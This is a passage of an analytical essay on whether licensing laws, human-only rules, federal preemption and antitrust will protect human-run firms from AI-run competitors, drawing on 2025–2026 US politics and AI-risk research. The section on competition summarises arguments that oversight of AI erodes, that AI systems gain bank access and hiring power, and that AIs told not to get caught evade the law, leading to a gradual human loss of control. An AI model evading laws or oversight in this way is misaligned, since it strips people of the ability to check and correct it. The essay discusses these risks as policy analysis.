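Ogilvie's earlier research on the Black Forest found that weavers' guilds kept their power into the nineteenth century with the help of village courts and state officials, who acted against outsiders. English clothiers also faced a restrictive law, but they had little to fear from it because nobody enforced it.

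**Rival jurisdictions.** Basel's ribbons competed with those of towns that obeyed the emperor's ban on ribbon looms. Wisconsin, a dairy state, banned yellow margarine in 1895, but residents drove to Illinois to buy it, and the state repealed the ban in 1967. Getting heart surgery across a border is harder than buying margarine there, but getting legal advice from a chatbot is easier.

**Consumer demand.** Tesla's customers wanted a particular car and would go to some trouble to get it. Lawmakers who refused them turned people against them who would otherwise have ignored dealer law. AI services that people already use every day will have customers to defend them from the start.

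**Compensation.** The French minister Turgot abolished the Paris guilds in February 1776. He lost his post in May, and the government restored the guilds in August. When the revolutionary assembly abolished guilds again in 1791, it refunded part of what masters had paid to join, and the guilds did not return. The refunds were only part of the reason, because the Revolution had also removed many of the guilds' protectors. A clearer example is the 1960 agreement in which the longshoremen's union on the American West Coast accepted new machinery in exchange for about $5 million a year from employers, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages.

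In the earlier example of the licensing rule, AI companies could in principle charge customers a little more, pay the professionals their $80 million a year and leave everyone better off. But the professionals would have reason to distrust the offer, because once the legislature had repealed the rule, they would have little power to make the companies keep paying. A fund paid in advance, or a tax written into the same law, would be more credible. New South Wales, for example, paid taxi licence holders from a levy of A$1 a trip after it legalized Uber.

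### The campaigns for human-only rules

Unions and professional associations are asking legislatures for new barriers. The UC Berkeley Labor Center counted more than 350 state bills on workplace technology in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to Regulate Workplace Tech as Automation, Monitoring Spread Across Sectors* (2025). Some would require employers to tell workers when an algorithm manages them. Others would prevent or limit the replacement of teachers, nurses, translators, court reporters, news writers and commercial truck drivers.

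The laws that have passed are narrower. Oregon and California forbid companies to advertise a chatbot as a licensed nurse, which restricts the product's marketing more than its functions. Illinois bars community colleges from replacing their teachers with AI, and Nevada bars AI from school counselling. Long Beach, California, limits self-checkout in shops.

Nurses and teachers already have licences and strong unions, so their success fits Olson's theory. Translators are mostly unlicensed and often work alone, and many lost work to software before they had any comparable protection. A profession without an organization may find it hard to build one in time.

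Unions can also get protection by contract. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a rule that studios may not treat AI as a writer. Dockworkers on the East Coast struck in 2024 and later won limits on automated equipment. Such contracts bind only the employers that sign them, and a new AI-run studio with no writers would have no one to bargain with.

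### The human-in-the-loop exemption

Technology companies have opposed many of these bills, but they have also asked for exceptions. *US states debate 'human in the loop' exemption in proposed AI legislation* (Miller, 2025) reports that companies and their lobbyists wanted states to exempt AI systems that involve a human. They argued that the exemption would encourage innovation and make the rules easier to follow. Consumer advocates warned that it could help companies escape regulation.

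The effect of such an exemption depends on how much the human must do. Suppose a state requires tests and records that cost $10 per AI decision, but exempts any decision that a person approves. If nominal sign-off is enough and costs 4 cents a decision, an AI-run firm would pay that instead of the $10. The compliance cost t cannot exceed the cost of the cheapest approval that satisfies the law.

If the exemption required a real six-minute review, which costs $12, an AI-run firm would do better to pay for the tests. A human-run firm whose staff already spend that long on each case would qualify at no extra cost. A strict exemption could favour human-run firms, while a loose one would let firms avoid the whole law at almost no cost.

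New York City has had a rule of this kind since July 2023. Employers must publish a bias audit of an automated hiring tool, but only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and they judge for themselves whether it does. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. The researchers could not tell whether each of the others did not use such tools, had broken the law, or had decided that the law did not apply because it had human recruiters.

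### Spending in the 2026 elections

AI executives and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections through two rival networks of super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums). Leading the Future, backed by Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and Public First says it spent more than $63 million.

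Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from election filings that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Later figures in NDTV Profit were $15 million for Bores and $8 million against him. He lost the primary in June.

The victory hurt Leading the Future, because OpenAI employees objected and Brockman dropped plans to give the group another $25 million. As voters grew angrier about data centres and jobs, the networks avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

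Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, while Public First's won 10 of 17. These results are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates who were almost certain to win. The candidates it backed also did not always agree with it. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation.

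Olson's theory works best when few voters are paying attention. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good to society, so a legislator who sided with AI companies risked losing more votes than donations could easily win back. Licensing rules for accountants or surveyors may never get this much attention, so a small group could still prevail there.

The two networks disagreed mainly about safety rules for the companies that develop AI models, not about licences. Public First's donors might welcome strict testing of AI models and still want the models to replace lawyers.

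Lobbying money can be most effective in blocking a new law. NDTV Profit notes that a federal bill has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, so a determined opponent can often stop or weaken it. The same difficulty protects existing licensing rules, as it did New York's driver rule. An AI company that wanted to practise medicine nationwide would have to change the law state by state.

### The executive order on state AI laws

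The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. The president's order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to withhold some broadband money from states that have them. It also asked two federal commissions to consider whether their rules could override state laws.

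An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The order argues that some states regulate business beyond their borders. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on housing pigs whose meat is sold there, even though nearly all the farms are in other states. A licensing requirement that applies equally to local and outside companies should be at least as safe from this argument.

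The order does not define "state AI law." Illinois's ban on AI therapy might count because it restricts AI by name, but a 1920s medical practice act that happens to exclude software probably would not. Older barriers may therefore be safer from the order than new ones.

Political pressure has so far done more than the courts to weaken or block state AI laws. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, a bill on AI safety plans died after the White House wrote to a Senate leader that it was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) also reports that the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then defeated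 a sitting senator in the primary with 69.5% of the vote.

### What federal preemption would reach

Congress could remove many barriers at once through preemption, which means overriding state and local laws with federal law, but it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, still wants one national standard. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

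The group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, has a better argument about small companies. He told a panel in December 2026 that conflicting state rules cost them the most, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). If learning each state's rules costs $20,000, an AI startup would need $1 million to operate in all 50 states, which is $100 per customer for a firm with 10,000 customers and $1 for one with a million. Preempting such rules would therefore help small AI-run firms far more than large ones.

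On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant what a company does before it releases the model, such as training and safety testing. States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI, so physician licensing and rules requiring a human to decide insurance claims would have survived.

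*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argued that courts would probably read the clause more broadly than its defenders claimed. For instance, a state that licensed medical AI might require the developer to pass a clinical test before release. The developer could then argue that the requirement regulated development, even though the state's purpose was to control medical practice. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year suspension because they expected technology companies to use it against state laws in court.

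*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft's sponsors have since split most of it into separate bills, which a House committee approved in July but had not reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July.

This bill would preempt much less. Under the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), states could not impose new duties on AI developers in three areas, all tied to catastrophic risk: publishing safety information, outside audits and reporting incidents. The section has no three-year limit. It expressly lets states regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, as long as the rules do not impose duties on how developers build, test or release models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois on the safety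 of advanced models as the main targets. A clinical test for a medical AI seems to fall outside these three areas, since an ordinary misdiagnosis is not a catastrophe that injures more than 50 people at once.

The election changed the bill's prospects again. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and President Trump could veto whatever passes.

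None of these versions would let an AI system practise medicine or law without a state's permission. Congress could go further and override state licensing law, as it did in 2018 when it let Department of Veterans Affairs clinicians treat patients by video in any state. A 2025 House bill from Republican David Schweikert would let AI systems prescribe drugs under federal law, but only in states that authorize it.

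### The antitrust limit on licensing boards

A profession that controls its licensing board can act against AI competitors without new legislation. The board could decide that an AI service amounts to unlicensed practice and order it to stop. American antitrust law limits this power because it forbids competitors from combining to keep others out of a market.

The leading case concerned teeth whitening in North Carolina. The state's dental board had eight members, six of them practising dentists elected by other dentists. In the early 2000s, beauty salons and mall kiosks began to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices rather than injuries. State law did not specify whether whitening counted as dentistry, but from 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling the newcomers or their suppliers to stop. It also warned mall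 owners, and the newcomers left the market.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, took action against North Carolina's dental board. The board argued that it was exempt because it was part of the state, and states are normally exempt from antitrust law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. If people active in a profession control its board, the board is exempt only when it carries out a clear state policy and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not work in the same market.

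Medical software has already benefited from this ruling. In 2015 the Texas Medical Board adopted a rule that would generally have required a doctor to examine patients in person before prescribing drugs by phone or video. Teladoc, which offers remote appointments, sued the board under antitrust law. A federal judge blocked the rule and later found that the state had not supervised the board closely enough to exempt it from antitrust law. In 2017 the Texas legislature allowed doctors to treat new patients remotely, and Teladoc dropped the case.

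An AI company could bring a similar lawsuit if a board of physicians or lawyers stretched an unclear statute to cover the company's product. Tesla has tried the same approach against Louisiana's motor vehicle commission, where car dealers hold many of the seats. In 2024 a federal appeals court revived Tesla's claim that the commission was biased and told the lower court to reconsider the antitrust claim. Utah's physicians did not face this problem because their board could only advise.

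The ruling does not protect AI companies from a clear statute. When Illinois's legislature reserves therapy for humans, it acts as the state itself, so antitrust law does not apply. A state can also keep a board's decision in force by having a neutral official review and approve it.

Professions may also legally lobby for such laws, even if their only aim is to get rid of competitors. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). In that case, railroads had secretly funded a publicity campaign against trucks and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads.

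## What researchers on AI risk and growth conclude about legal barriers

Some researchers on AI risk expect competition to weaken the laws that protect human-run organizations, whatever individual legislatures decide. On this view, a profession could lose its customers even if legislatures always voted in its favor. Other researchers expect laws and institutions to slow the spread of AI for decades.

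### Why competition might defeat the barriers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. Voting and consumer choice give people some control, but the paper argues that institutions also serve people because institutions can't function without them. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what people want, and governments need taxpayers to fund them and soldiers to obey them. Once AI can do this work, institutions no longer need people for it.

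A company can copy an AI manager for the price of the computing power, and the copy never needs rest. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind competitors, perhaps far enough to fail. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how oversight might disappear. A company checks its AI's work carefully at first, but after months without finding a mistake, it stops checking to save money. It then gives the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Rivals that refuse to do the same lose business.

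AI-run firms might also prefer to deal with each other. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that describes companies favouring fully automated trading partners because they complete deals faster. A human-run supplier could then lose customers even if its prices were competitive.

Existing law can widen the cost gap. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human workers, while AI systems work in what Kulveit and colleagues call a "regulatory vacuum". An American employer pays a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages and nothing comparable on an AI subscription. Licensing laws and human-decision mandates already restrict AI, so "vacuum" is too strong, but those rules cover particular jobs and decisions, whereas payroll taxes apply to nearly every employee.

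As human-run organizations shrink, they also lose the means to defend their legal protection. AI-run companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. People also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, so a licence could then protect a profession that few people want to join.

Hendrycks adds that competition may favour AI systems that evade the law, because an AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. In the survival example, an AI-run firm that paid fines averaging 20 per unit instead of spending 50 to comply could undercut law-abiding AI-run rivals as well as the human-run firm.

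### Why governments might stop protecting people

Governments could resist these pressures, but Kulveit and colleagues think the incentive to do so would weaken. A government that depends on taxes from its people's work has an interest in educating them and keeping them employed. The researchers compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which depends on income such as oil revenue and can ignore its citizens.

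At present, automation can cost a government money. Suppose a worker costs an employer $80,000 a year, of which the government collects $24,000 in income and payroll taxes, and an AI system then does the job for $20,000. If the employer keeps the $60,000 saving as profit and pays the 21% US federal corporate tax on it, the government collects $12,600, which is $11,400 less than before, leaving aside any tax on the AI supplier. The government would break even if the tax rate on the extra profit were 40%, and would gain from each lost job at any higher rate.

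The evidence from oil states is mixed. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more autocratic. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in how the state is funded. However, an oil state still needs people to staff its police and courts, while in the disempowerment argument AI could replace them too.

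Rivalry between states could add to the pressure to remove legal barriers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that national power used to depend on wealth and population but will increasingly depend on how many advanced AI chips a country has and how good the AI systems running on them are. A government that accepted this would see less value in a large human workforce and have more reason to remove rules that kept its chips idle.

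### What these authors want from regulation

Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue to support people and subsidize their participation in important industries. But they expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more valuable the activity a rule prevents, the more companies gain by evading it. If only one country adopted strict rules, it might also fall behind countries whose people had less control.

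If the proposed tax raised enough money to support everyone, it would also make the government depend on AI profits, which is the condition the authors fear. They acknowledge the general problem that redistribution could protect people from the market while making them more dependent on the state.

Hendrycks is more hopeful about regulation. He recommends that governments regulate AI as they do aviation, where regulators must approve new aircraft before they enter service, and notes that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over two decades. Aviation rules often followed crashes, but he wants AI rules to come before the disasters. He also calls for cooperation between companies and between countries to remove the competitive pressure. That would address the cause he identifies, but it's much harder to achieve than a licensing law.

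*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends legal limits in the spirit of existing law for AI agents, but it also treats successful AI adoption as a source of national strength. Its policy would restrict what AI agents do but would not necessarily keep human-run organizations in business.

### Why adoption may be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan adds a later stage in which people and organizations adapt to the technology. A language model may pass a bar examination long before anyone turns it into a product a law firm can rely on, and the firm may then need years to reorganize its work.

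The electrification of factories shows why the last stage takes so long. The first factories to electrify replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. An AI-run hospital would similarly need new procedures, records and contracts, as well as a capable model.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, AI use lags decades behind what the technology can do, because of regulation and the way institutions work. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many costly mistakes to be good business, and think regulation should strengthen the incentive to keep people in control. More human work would then consist of supervising AI systems.

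On this view, an AI-run firm can be expensive to run even if its model does a task cheaply, because the firm must also pay for mistakes, insurance and the people who fix what goes wrong. While its total cost slowly falls, human-run firms can lower their own costs by adopting AI tools. A modest legal barrier might then protect them for a long time.

*AI as Normal Technology* does not argue against labour laws. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that the paper's argument does not extend to laws against harms AI already causes, including job losses. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, also criticize forecasters who expect advanced AI to dissolve human institutions.

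A reply titled *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The objection is fair, since electricity changed how factories worked but could not manage them. Slow adoption also doesn't rule out the gradual loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to think human-run firms have time, but weaker reasons to think they will survive in the long run.

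### Regulation in a growth forecast

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) judged it about as likely as not (33% to 66%) that AI able to do most human work would make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. They considered regulation one of the more serious obstacles but thought it unlikely (10% to 33%) to prevent such growth. Both later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they now have a commercial interest in the question.

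Some researchers argue that regulation could work for a while, because training advanced AI takes so much computing power that governments can find and control it. But better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed for the same performance, so regulators would need to watch more and more people, probably across the world and for decades. Throughout that time, governments and companies would have enormous incentives to give up the restrictions.

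They also considered laws that require human supervision in places such as courtrooms and hospitals. Such laws leave some tasks to people even if AI can do them. In one of their models, AI does the other tasks almost without limit, and human workers move to the tasks that remain. Let f be the share of tasks reserved for people. Let σ, the elasticity of substitution, measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, output grows by a factor of

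(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)).

| Share of tasks reserved for people (f) | Growth in output if σ = 1/3 | Growth in output if σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 times | 400 times |
| 10% | 32 times | 100 times |
| 25% | 8 times | 16 times |

If the law reserved a quarter of all tasks for people, output could still grow eightfold in the less favourable case, assuming almost unlimited AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that if AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could grow no more than tenfold, even with full automation.

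How long the economy takes to grow matters as much as its final size. An eightfold increase averages 30% a year only if it happens within about eight years, and a hundredfold increase spread over 40 years averages about 12% a year. Regulation could therefore prevent explosive growth, under the paper's definition, without preventing AI from transforming the economy. Explosive growth could also occur while the law still reserved a tenth of all tasks for people. So the 10% to 33% estimate is not the probability that legal protection for human-run firms will last.

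In the same model, protected workers do well. As automated goods become almost free, people spend most of their income on whatever remains scarce, so nearly all income goes to those who do the reserved tasks. A law that reserved only a tenth of tasks for people could keep human incomes high, provided that customers could not do without those tasks. But an AI-run firm could employ these workers, since the model does not require human management.

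### The size of the cost gap

Much of the disagreement is about how much cheaper AI-run firms become. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that companies will have less reason to fight AI regulation if AI turns out to be less valuable than growth models predict. If it turns out to be more valuable, the pressure to remove the rules will grow. Legal barriers may therefore last longest where AI-run firms have little advantage and human-run firms need little protection.

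The best place to measure the gap is a market with few legal barriers, such as online retail. A fair comparison would set AI-run firms against human-run firms that use AI tools, and would account for mistakes, insurance and any investor subsidy. If the AI-run firms' advantage kept growing for several years, that would support Kulveit and Hendrycks. If it settled at 10% or 20%, Narayanan and Kapoor would have the better case, because an ordinary compliance cost could offset it. Luna's shop in San Francisco has so far lost money, but one early experiment is weak evidence of where costs will settle.

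### Holding the line alone

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to work poorly unless most countries adopt them. Their argument is most convincing for goods and services that cross borders easily, such as the furniture in the earlier tariff example. A country can protect its clinics on its own, since few patients will travel abroad for a routine appointment.

Even a country that protects only local services produces less as a result. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the protective one grows by 2% a year while the permissive one grows by 4%. After 20 years, the permissive country's economy is 47% larger. Voters in the protective country might accept that, as some countries accept lower output in return for longer holidays. If the permissive country instead grew by 30% a year, its economy would be 11 times as large as the protective country's after only ten years,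 and the protective country's choice would be much harder to defend.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite as a warning Britain's attempt to stop skilled workers and textile machines from leaving the country. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints from the 1780s until Parliament repealed the bans in the 1840s. But Britain was trying to keep a technology from foreigners, while a licensing law restricts the use of a technology at home. The bans on ribbon looms are a closer precedent, and they failed partly because Basel allowed the looms.

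The two also think AI regulation will resemble nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, more than the strict regulation of nuclear power. They reason that AI offers far greater economic and military gains than nuclear power. The comparison with arms control suits the development of powerful AI systems. But a rule about who may run a clinic has little military importance, so it seems closer to the regulation of nuclear power stations, which many countries have kept strict for decades.

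The barriers would look durable if a large jurisdiction kept its human-decision rules for a decade after its main trading partners had dropped theirs, and weak if governments repealed such rules because companies were investing elsewhere. Recent evidence is mixed. The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI, partly to help its companies compete, while California has added rules on dismissing workers.

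### Customers who use AI themselves

Licensing rules usually stop an unlicensed company from selling a service, but they rarely stop people from doing the work for themselves. In American federal courts, for example, people may represent themselves, though a company must hire a lawyer. Someone who drafts their own will or contests a parking fine with a chatbot's help may not need a licensed professional.

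Clients who use AI themselves could hurt a protected firm even if no AI-run rival entered its market. Suppose a law firm earns 70% of its income from advice and documents and 30% from court appearances for companies. If half of its advice and document clients turn to a chatbot, the firm loses 35% of its income without any change in the law. Business customers may go further, since a company with one in-house lawyer could use AI for work it used to send to an outside firm.

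Some professionals are much harder to bypass because the law gives their decisions an effect that the customer's own decisions lack. Pharmacists will not accept prescriptions that patients write for themselves, and a bank may insist on accounts signed by a licensed auditor. Surgeons and nurses are also hard to bypass because a chatbot cannot do the physical work.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, workers who do reserved tasks earn high incomes only because nothing can easily replace those tasks. Bypass also undermines this result, because customers can refuse to pay a high price for the licensed service if a free chatbot gives them an adequate substitute.

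Sales by licensed firms are better evidence of whether customers are getting around a licensing law than the number of people who consult chatbots, because many of those people would never have paid a professional. The law would still be protecting the firms if they sold as many simple wills and first consultations per person as before, but a fall in sales while the law stayed the same would mean that customers were getting around it. Those customers would also lose the protection the licence was meant to give them, such as a professional's insurance and the chance to complain to a board.

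### Military rivalry and domestic law

Governments that fear defeat could accept risks they would otherwise reject. Hendrycks imagines leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of AI weapons but expect certain defeat without them. These leaders might rationally take the risk. Similarly, *AI is Not Normal Technology* warns the United States not to slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

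Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so they do not answer this argument directly. But a government can automate its armed forces and still require human doctors. The EU's AI Act, for instance, exempts systems used only for military purposes. Military rivalry can even preserve protective laws. Supporters of the Jones Act have long argued that the United States needs its own ships and sailors in wartime.

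Rivalry threatens civilian rules mainly because a larger economy can pay for a larger army. A rival with an economy 47% larger would be a concern, but one with an economy 11 times larger could outspend its neighbour on weapons many times over with a small part of its income. The danger to civilian rules therefore depends heavily on the size of the cost gap.

Military exemptions are weak evidence that civilian barriers will fall. It would be stronger evidence if a government suspended medical licensing or the right to a human decision and gave national security as its reason. If labour taxes fell as a share of public revenue and workers then lost legal protection, that would support the fiscal part of the disempowerment argument. If the tax share fell but the protection survived several changes of government, Norway would look like a better guide than that argument.

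### What delay costs and what it could buy

Barriers can also protect organizations that deserve to fail. In the earlier liability example, a human-run clinic injured ten of its 10,000 patients a year and an AI-run clinic injured five. If those rates held in a country with 10 million patients, keeping AI-run clinics out would cause 5,000 extra injuries a year. Such barriers would also protect human-run companies that treat people badly, as Cigna's patients say the company did.

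The usual reply is that a delay may be worth its cost if it prevents a mistake that nobody can undo. Let C be the yearly cost of the barriers and n the number of years they last. Let L be the loss if people permanently lost control of important institutions, and p the amount by which the delay reduces the probability of that loss. Leaving aside any discount for later years, the delay is worthwhile if

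n × C < p × L.

Suppose the barriers cost 1% of national income a year for ten years, and a permanent loss of control would be as bad as losing 20 years of income. To justify its cost, the delay would need to reduce the probability of losing control by only half a percentage point. But it might not reduce that probability at all if no one uses the time to make AI safer or institutions stronger.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could use the time gained by delay to measure how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much of national income goes to AI rather than to workers or ordinary capital. Researchers could use it to develop faster democratic procedures and AI representatives that argue for people's interests. They also admit that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the gradual loss of human control, so their case for delay rests partly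 on the hope that someone will find one.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulated the loss of people's ability to govern. Without safeguards, the loss became irreversible after 15 to 20 years. With procedures for challenging AI decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention to important problems, this took 25 to 35 years. The simulation is weak evidence for these timescales because it reflects its author's assumptions about how institutions decline, but it illustrates how a safeguard could delay the loss by a decade or more without preventing it.

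Delay can also make the eventual change more abrupt. If the AI-run firm's cost in the survival example fell by 30% a year while the barrier stood, the cost gap would grow from 40 to about 79 in three years. Repealing the barrier all at once would then expose human-run firms to a much stronger competitor. A legislature could instead relax the rule in stages as the AI passes tests, as Utah plans to do with prescriptions.

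The time gained from a legal barrier is less useful if people lose their skills while it stands. Airlines have faced this problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. Sahoo proposes that people make some important government decisions without relying on an AI's recommendation, even if this is slower, because people who stop deliberating become worse at it. A hospital could apply the same idea by having its physicians diagnose some patients before seeing the AI's answer.
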